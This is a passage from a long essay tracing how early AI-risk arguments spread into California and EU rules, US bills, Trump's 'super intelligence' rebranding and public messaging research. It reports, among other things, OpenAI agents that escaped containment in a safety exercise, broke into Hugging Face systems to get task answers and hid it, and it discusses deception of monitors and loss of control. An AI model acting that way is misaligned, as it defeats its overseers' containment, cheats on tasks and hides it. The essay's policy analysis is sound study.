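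California thus mainly holds companies to what they have written about themselves and does not set a limit on acceptable risk. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. But SB 53 also contains a provision that Yudkowsky and colleagues might have recognized in 2010. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has died, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

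European officials preserved more of the argument. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "systemic risk", a broad category that includes harm to public health and fundamental rights. Within months of the Bletchley Declaration, legislators had copied its phrase about issues of control and "alignment with human intent" word for word into the Act's preamble. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. One is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists possible sources, including deception, "resistance to goal modification", "power-seeking behaviour" and self-improvement.

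The list is almost the same as Bostrom's instrumental goals of 2012. Prediction 7 was that the steps of the argument would disappear as it spread, but here they survived in administrative law, probably because Bengio was one of the chairs of the drafting. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they choose the criteria themselves. The code is voluntary, but the duties it helps companies meet are mandatory, and from August 2026 the Commission could fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

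### The word "superintelligence" returns

The founders' own vocabulary had returned to Congress by 2025. That year the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a U.S. Senate bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. The bill covered systems that might "pose existential threats to humanity" and called for options, potentially including nationalization, to prevent or manage "artificial superintelligence". In March 2026 Bernie Sanders sponsored a draft Senate bill proposing a moratorium on new data centres. He quoted the 2023 open letter requesting a six-month pause and a later call by Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to prohibit superintelligence.

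That September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements to the same end. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher. A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

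The definition is wider than the founders'. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. Most researchers would call a machine that only equals people at many tasks AGI, and it would fall well short of Bostrom's superintelligence. Reporters then narrowed the definition. Cappelletti and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both described a system that "exceeds" human ability. News readers therefore saw a version closer to the founders' meaning, and milder in its effects, than the one in the sponsors' summary.

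The bill would also ban "precursor" characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, starting with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design weapons of mass destruction. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

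Several of the traits the bill prohibits are steps in the original argument. The bill drops Bostrom's reasoning about why a machine would do such things and bans the ability to do them. This is easier to enforce, since a tester can find out what a model can do more readily than what it is aiming at, but the ban is broad. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, points out that the sponsors announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. However, the models most likely to produce those breakthroughs may also be the ones that know enough biology to help with a weapon.

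A narrower proposal followed in November, when Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. Casar later proposed a "skinny bill" against it, which he thought might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it. The term will be hard to define because programmers at every large AI company already use AI to write code for the next model. Good and Yudkowsky didn't have to say when such help becomes self-improvement, because they expected the change to be too fast to miss.

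Other members of Congress used the vocabulary more loosely. Sherman's discussion draft from June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, listed "widespread loss of human oversight or control" alongside signs of "self awareness" in a model. The founding community had argued at length that an AI can be dangerous without being conscious, so the draft seems to combine an idea from the mailing lists with one from films. The same month, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, kept to the language of Bletchley in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They titled the first part of their draft "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance".

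### Trump's "super intelligence"

The day before Sanders and Casar published their bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "all United States documents" would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Walker (2026) noted in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that the term already had another meaning and that nobody knew whether Trump meant to invoke it. The rest of the speech suggests that he did not, since he compared warnings about AI to what he called the hoax of climate change and promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in".

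Trump had first tested names in several polls on his social network, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of them. People were protesting against data centres at the time and worrying about their jobs, and his advisers had warned that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. Trump wanted a more attractive name for an unpopular product, which is the plainest motive for any change of wording since the 1990s.

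On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. Its purpose, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The week before, Trump had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police themselves. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), he had not yet said what powers the task force would have.

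Under this usage, even a spam filter counts as super intelligence. Within two days in September, President Trump promised to encourage super intelligence and two members of Congress proposed prison for building something with what sounds like the same name. Drexler lost control of the word "nanotechnology" in a similar way, but chemists adopted it because it brought them money, whereas Trump seems simply to have liked the sound of "super intelligence."

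### Human control between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi made a state visit to Washington in the week of Trump's speech, and Roll Call reported calls for him and Trump to go further. Sanders wanted limits including a ban on superintelligence, while Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". After the visit, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

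When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this into a written statement.

"Human control" can mean at least two things here. In the military sense, it means that a person must approve each strike. The founding community was concerned with whether anyone could still correct or switch off a machine that resisted correction. A government could fully comply with the military rule without solving this second problem, because an officer who approves every strike on a machine's advice may be serving the machine's goals. The Chinese phrase is broad enough to cover both meanings, as well as state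 control of AI, which Beijing would want for its own reasons. Diplomats often prefer such broad phrases. The two governments can use this one to begin talking, but an inspector could not check whether anyone was complying with it.

### Dilution, return, or both

The definitions now in law or before Congress differ from the original idea in what sets them off and in what happens next.

| Text | What sets it off | What follows |
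|---|---|---|
| Original argument | A machine that could cause extinction or permanent loss of humanity's future | On Yudkowsky's view after 2002, nobody should build it until the builder knows it is safe |
| SB 53 | A risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Published plans, reports and fines |
| EU code of practice | People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Assessment, and no release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable |
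| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Broadly human-level ability, or one precursor trait | Prohibition and prison |

The summits, apart from Seoul, diluted the original ideas, but the laws don't fit that description well. California lowered the threshold of harm to include lesser disasters, but imposed firmer duties than any declaration did. European officials kept the mechanism of the original argument and left out its conclusion about extinction. In 2026, it was mainly the vocabulary that returned. The Sanders bill restored the founders' conclusion and much of their remedy, with a wider definition, while Trump restored only the word "superintelligence". A search for that word in official documents would show a sharp revival in 2026 but miss the EU code, which preserves more of the reasoning than most texts that use the word.

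*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) offers a different account of how such ideas affect governments. It compares a statement by MIRI with Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, and argues that each treats the future as largely fixed, which narrows the choices that policymakers consider. In this account, fear of extinction leads to central control, enthusiasm for technology leads to no regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile. However, the paper examines only one text per group, so it can't show how these texts influenced officials. Governments also seem to have mixed these stories freely in this period. For example, the EU included loss of control in a law about fundamental rights, and Trump used the founders' word while pursuing Andreessen's programme.

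### Party politics, China and real incidents

Party politics best explains the American renamings. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, and the first new name followed in less than five months, though no discovery had made AI look safer. Party politics explains the British renaming less well, because the Labour government had already been in office for seven months when it renamed the institute. It did so three days after Vance's speech in Paris, which suggests that ministers were considering how Washington would react. They also had a substantive reason, since they had just refused to sign a statement that they thought neglected national security.

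Opinion on the return of the founders' words does not split neatly along party lines. Hawley is a conservative Republican, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both oppose data centres. Groups that share the fear do not all agree on the remedy. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, and Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026) reports that an industry coalition was already asking them for standards.

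The United States competed with China throughout these years, so competition alone cannot explain changes in either direction. Biden had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year before both countries signed the Bletchley text. But American leaders changed how they used the rivalry. DeepSeek's release of a strong, cheap model in January 2025 made a Chinese lead easier to imagine, and Vance and Trump both cited the race as a reason to move fast. "Whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September 2026. Bostrom might have used the same words as a warning. By November Trump was discussing guardrails with Xi. The rivalry supports both positions, because a country that fears losing can speed up or try to get its rival to slow down.

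Real incidents probably best explain why Sanders moved from data centres to a ban on superintelligence. He announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office said there was a "frightening new story" about AI companies nearly every day. Sanders also mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to their task. They tried to hide it, while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking the rules. Common Dreams presented the bill as a response to this and to similar lapses at Anthropic and Meta.

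The incidents made one old argument much easier to put to a voter. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues had to ask readers to imagine a machine that would deceive its makers to reach a harmless-looking goal, but by the autumn of 2026 a senator could describe what had happened that summer. The movement in Congress had begun before the incidents, with the bill of 2025 and the data-centre draft of March 2026. Not everyone who heard of the incidents was persuaded, and Trump called the fears a hoax in the same month that Sanders called for a ban.

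## Retelling AI risk to the public, 2014 to 2026

Few of the voters Sanders and Trump addressed had read Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Most had heard about AI risk from a headline, a video or a friend, who had often heard about it from someone else. Psychologists have studied how a warning changes as people pass it on, though the warning they used was about a chemical, not AI.

### How a warning changes along a chain

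In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how people pass on information about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people, hardly any of whom had heard of triclosan. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of it, then discussed it with a second person, without the articles and with no time limit. The second person then talked to a third, and so on.

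Moussaïd and colleagues listed 61 pieces of information from the conversations and followed each one down its chain. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces. Thirteen reached the next position and three reached the last, all of them distorted. People had added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. After the first two positions, a piece of information had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each step, so it had about a one-in-three chance of surviving five more steps. The chains also diverged. On average, 53 percent of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87 percent was missing by the tenth. One group came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

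Moussaïd and colleagues measured the sense of danger separately, by marking each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Negative and positive statements both became rarer along the chain, but the positive ones disappeared faster. On their fitted curves, about 24 percent of the negative statements and 11 percent of the positive ones remained at the tenth position. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to keep negative statements and drop positive ones, while less worried people tended to do the reverse, though this correlation was fairly weak, at 0.25.

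Listeners then moved part of the way toward what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues modelled this as

new view = old view + s × (message − old view)

where 0 is no danger, 1 is extreme danger, and the message is the share of the speaker's judgements that are negative. They estimated s at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message of 0.8 therefore ends at 0.58, and passes on a version that suits the new view. In computer simulations of 50 retellings, the message usually became almost entirely alarming or almost entirely reassuring, depending largely on what the group had believed at the start. That is the most striking result in the paper, but it comes from the model and not from people.

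Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, repeated a single link of the chain with 146 people, half of whom first went through a stressful task. Statements in the articles were 55 percent neutral, 36 percent negative and 9 percent positive, compared with 44, 43 and 13 percent in the unstressed participants' messages. Negative statements outnumbered positive ones by four to one in the articles and by a little over three to one in these messages. The retellings were therefore more opinionated than the articles but not more one-sided, and people mainly left out neutral information. As before, people who were more concerned at the start wrote more alarming messages.

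Retelling may distort information about AI more than information about triclosan. Researchers who later compared nuclear power with food additives found that retellings slanted more toward bad news about nuclear power, which people dreaded more, and that showing people the original text again did little to correct this. Others have tested chains of language models. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found that a model's summaries favoured threatening content much as people's do. But Perez and colleagues (2024) found that the results depend on the instructions, since models change a text more when the task is open-ended than when they are asked only to rephrase it.

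These experiments support part of prediction 7, that conclusions survive retelling better than the reasons behind them. People kept passing on a verdict about triclosan after the facts about it had dropped out, though they had nothing to gain from a simpler version. But Moussaïd and colleagues counted facts, not steps in an argument, and found that no kind of information was more likely to be lost than another. Retelling also doesn't always make people more afraid. Among people who already think a danger is silly, it should make the idea sound sillier.

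### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known illustration of AI risk is a machine that turns the world into paperclips. The earliest known mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He wrote that the victory of a hostile AI would disturb him because he expected it to have none of the qualities that might make it a worthy successor, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not say how an AI would come to have that goal. His point was that a very powerful mind could fill the universe with something worthless.

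Bostrom used the same example in a paper that he presented in Germany that summer. He probably wrote it months earlier, so nobody can say which of them thought of the example first. He kept the arbitrary goal and added that the machine would resist any attempt to change it. He also explained that the machine has this goal because well-meaning programmers made a big mistake when they designed its goals. Readers could now conclude that the danger came from what the programmers wrote down. If Yudkowsky's later account is right, Bostrom's version left out the premise that people may not be able to choose the machine's goal.

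In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom moved the paperclip-making AI into a factory, where it manages production and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This version is easier to picture, but the goal is no longer arbitrary, since a paperclip manufacturer does want paperclips. Someone who hears only the story will miss Bostrom's point, explained elsewhere in the book, that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The mistake also looks smaller, as if the owner had merely forgotten to set a limit, though Bostrom had argued two years earlier that a limit would not solve the problem.

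The press usually tells a shorter version. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes a powerful AI given "the directive to maximize the number of paperclips in existence", even if it has to eliminate people. The article does not explain why eliminating people would help, so it leaves out instrumental convergence. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a protester at a February 2026 march in London, who had a master's degree in computational intelligence, said his main concern was being turned into Bostrom's proverbial paperclip. He probably knew the rest of the argument, but anyone who first heard it from him would learn only how it ends.

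Yudkowsky says that people drew the wrong lesson from the paperclip maximizer. In 2018 he explained that he had meant an AI that nobody had asked to make paperclips. Its goal would look random to us, and the most efficient way to satisfy it would happen to be making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Researchers now call this a failure of inner alignment, in which an AI acquires a different goal from the one its developers tried to give it, as opposed to a failure of outer alignment, in which the developers try to give it the wrong goal. LessWrong's wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, now makes the same correction and uses the name "squiggle maximizer" so that readers won't assume someone wanted the squiggles.

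The two versions call for different remedies. If the danger is a badly worded order, an AI that understands what people mean removes most of it, and language models already understand such orders well. Someone who knows only the factory story could reasonably conclude that events have refuted it. But if training can produce goals that nobody chose, better understanding helps little, because the AI may know exactly what people meant and still pursue a different goal.

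The surviving messages only partly support Yudkowsky's memory. The March 2003 message mentions neither molecules nor a failed attempt to give an AI some other goal. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message with the fuller idea, and nobody seems to have claimed it. But his 2004 example of an AI that learns to make tiny smiling faces is close to what he says he meant, so he held a similar idea around then.

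LessWrong's account of the paperclip maximizer's origin has changed too. An older entry, *Paperclip Maximizer*, credited Bostrom. On the Alignment Forum, a sister site, the revision history of *Paperclip maximizer* shows that an editor replaced a reference to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky with a reference to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. Members of the founding community thus gave three accounts of the origin, even though they had searchable archives and a strong interest in the question.

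### The fidelity model

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism described the "fidelity model," the reasoning behind its attempts to protect complicated ideas from this sort of loss. Its staff judged each way of spreading ideas by how many related ideas it could cover, how deeply it could cover them, whether the setting encouraged people to change their minds, and whether the speaker found out what the listener had understood. A long conversation or a conference lasting several days does well by these standards, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails all four.

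The centre's staff had learned this from "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Its supporters had defended it in a philosophy journal and a hundred-page thesis, where they considered questions such as who would take the job otherwise. Then they gave interviews, and the press ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The staff became wary of the mass media because they feared that someone who met the crude version first and disliked it might never listen to the better one. They also feared that the movement's ideas would weaken over time until they resembled what everybody else already thought.

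The policy could only govern what the movement's own people said. If they avoided reporters, reporters would get the argument from people who knew it less well. In October 2014 Elon Musk had told an audience at MIT that AI developers were "summoning the demon", and that December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Hawking gave part of the reason, that a machine could redesign itself much faster than people evolve, but neither man explained in those remarks why a machine's goals would conflict with ours.

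The triclosan experiments also raise a difficulty for the fidelity model, which ranks unhurried personal conversation highly. Participants passed on information this way and still lost most of it. They were not experts, and an expert would have done better at the first step. But the number of steps probably matters as much as the medium. A newspaper article loses a lot of detail, but only once, because a million people can read the same text and critics can check it. An idea that spreads only by conversation has to pass through many people to reach a million.

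Passing on an argument in full detail also passes on its errors, and people who will give up a weekend to learn about an idea are unlikely to be its harshest critics. Garfinkel complained that the classic arguments about AI received too little scrutiny, and one would expect that lack of scrutiny in a community that spread them this way. It is also hard to justify explaining the danger mainly to promising recruits if AI endangers everyone.

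The policy also depended on having time. Slow growth among well-informed supporters makes sense when ideas have a generation to spread, but after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many people in AI safety thought they might have only a few years.

### From one sentence to a bestseller

The *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023 was only 22 words long and left out nearly all detail to reach more people, but it was still misreported. UnHerd wrote that the chief executives who signed it had acknowledged that the risk of extinction from AI was on a par with that from pandemics or nuclear war. The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside those two, not that the risks were equally large. Someone could sign because they thought AI was neglected, while thinking nuclear war much more likely.

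Wilson argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that major media mostly stopped discussing extinction over the next couple of years. His example was Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, which the press covered as a struggle over leadership and company direction, with little about the risks of AI.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers that became a bestseller. The title leaves out a condition stated in the text, that the builders use anything like today's methods and knowledge. But the book restores the premise that the paperclip story lost, that training may give an AI goals nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares answer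 further objections on a website.

Readers can thus find the argument at several lengths, which partly addresses the concern behind the fidelity model. But far more people will have seen the title than the website, and the title is a flat prediction of death. Someone who remembers only the title knows how worried Yudkowsky and Soares are but almost nothing about their reasons.

By 2026 campaigners were also paying to reach people who would never read such a book. The Future of Life Institute has spent millions on paid media, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology entrepreneur. The institute also funds people who make videos about AI for their own audiences. These creators have an advantage over newspapers because their followers already trust them. But the triclosan experiments suggest that followers will absorb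 a creator's opinion of the danger more reliably than the institute's reasons for it. Viewers may also trust a warning less when they learn who paid for it.

### Which warnings move people to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab tested this in a preregistered experiment with 3,467 British adults. It randomly assigned them to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. According to the forum essay, environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the 14 would show how extinction compared with the other harms, not the percentage of readers it moved. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

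The lab had no obvious reason to want this result. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised to help AI safety campaigners turn widespread concern into active support. It also warned that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it. The essay, by contrast, argued for a change of message, using figures chosen to support it.

Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a similar conclusion from a test with 1,063 people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. They work for campaign and communications groups, so they also have a professional interest in message testing being valuable. The two studies had similar results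 for extinction but not for jobs, which were only a middling motive in the British trial.

Campaigners can easily confuse worry about AI with willingness to act on it. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but that the environment was the issue that made people most willing to act. This may be because people can go to a planning meeting about a data centre but cannot do much about a foreign army's drones. Extinction risk is also hard for people to act on, and would be even if everyone accepted the argument for it.

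Both studies predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In July and August the consultancy Engagious played messages to small groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raises future catastrophe. This story worked with both men and women, conservative and liberal. Focus groups cannot show how many people would respond this way, but these suggest that people accept warnings of catastrophe more easily after a real example, which campaigners did not have in March.

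In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Those who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence that such talk does not distract readers, but it does not show whether politicians or funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one subject for the other.

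Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles, up to 2016, and found that those about AI were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although fear of losing control had grown towards the end of that period. The forum essay cites a later survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, a communications group, in which 36 percent worried about losing control of AI, compared with 67 percent two years before. Differences between the surveys may partly explain the fall. If the fall is real, it happened while campaigners were talking about the danger more.

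Polls from 2026 show a public that is uneasy about AI, mostly for reasons other than human extinction. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a King's College London survey of over 4,500 people, in which seven in ten worried about the economic effects of job losses. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports another British poll from that June, in which 42 percent of 2,055 adults said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns. When pollsters asked British adults to name three likely causes of human extinction, without suggesting any, only about 9 percent mentioned AI, while 58 percent mentioned climate change.

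People give much stronger answers when a question supplies the idea. In a poll of American voters for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign for human control of AI, 80 percent wanted to keep humans in charge, with strong oversight and accountable companies, and 10 percent preferred fast development with light regulation. Few people would choose the second option as the campaign worded it. The answers show that human control is popular as a principle, but they are weak evidence of how many voters think they might lose it or would change their vote over it.

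### Should campaigners begin with jobs?

The forum essay concludes from such findings that campaigners should start with harms people can see, build public support that politicians cannot ignore, and use it to win rules that also restrain the most powerful models. Independent testing, incident reports and outside oversight would help with both the visible harms and the risks from those models. The essay's example is the campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after seeing harmful material online. He began with what Instagram had shown her, and his campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more.

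The essay's comparison between the London march and a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town is weaker. Roughly 300 people joined the march, the largest PauseAI had held, while the petition drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the data centre. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and the petitioners lived near the site and were contesting a decision they could win.

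People who start with a local complaint may also be satisfied once someone settles it. If a company moves its data centre to another county or pays for the water, the neighbours have what they wanted, but the company's models are just as powerful. A worker who fears for a job may prefer a tax on automation to a treaty on superintelligence. The essay admits that nobody has shown that a narrow grievance will grow into rules for frontier AI. One reader replied that the risk of extinction was "massively overblown" and that they would join a movement about visible harms, but not one solely about extinction. Such a person would enlarge the coalition but would have good reason to oppose a pause justified mainly by the risk of extinction.

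The London march was an early attempt at such a coalition. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses mainly on existing harms and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. One of Pull the Plug's founders had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Illustrators worried about the theft of their work walked beside people worried about extinction, and one speaker, who had won a lawsuit against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. "We do not agree on everything," PauseAI's chief executive told the crowd, but he said they had all concluded that AI should slow down. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success in bringing together AI ethics and AI safety, which had long opposed each other. The organizers managed this by agreeing on a demand and leaving the reasons open, much as the 2023 statement had expressed agreement on a priority.

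Climate campaigners have more experience with this problem. They linked warming that people could not yet feel to the traffic pollution they were breathing, and Transformer counts this among the movement's successes. The link was physical, because the same fuel causes both. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that researches audiences and trains speakers whom those audiences trust.

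Some everyday harms from AI are connected to the risk of extinction. A company that cannot stop its chatbot from encouraging a teenager's delusions does not fully control what it has trained, which is a reason to doubt that it could control something more powerful. AI's water use has no such connection. Campaigners who raise it mainly to recruit people for another cause risk making their new allies feel used when they find out. But people can honestly hold both concerns, and many evidently do.

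### The dispute over "free will"

On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that AI leaders were arguing about whether people should one day hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, wrote that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do this, and in many cases should. She also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta had warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman against a loss of "agency and control", though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

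Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it do a particular job such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks would often save lives. He also accused his rivals of what Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, calls "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report.

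Axios and Amodei were partly addressing different questions. Axios had described a debate about giving AI some power to decide, under a headline about "surrendering human free will." Amodei firmly denied the headline's claim. But his denial does not settle what his employees believe, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his own earlier remarks. He had reason to be careful, since Anthropic had gone public only six days earlier. His rivals also gained from the story, because they could present themselves as defenders of human control while building much the same technology.

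The idea that a superintelligence should help shape the future was older than any of these companies. The founding community had wanted such a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was a plan for one that would act on humanity's considered wishes. As the argument spread, people mostly forgot the hope for a good superintelligence and remembered the fear of a bad one, so readers in 2026 could mistake the idea for Anthropic's invention.

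Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a job is sensible for cars and medicines but harder to apply to building AI. Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90 percent of its code in September and was speeding up the development of its next model. Writing code is a job, but an AI that does most of it may influence what its successors are like, and those successors will do many other jobs. Amodei seems to have seen this difficulty, because he added that it may make sense to limit how far AI can develop more powerful systems by itself.
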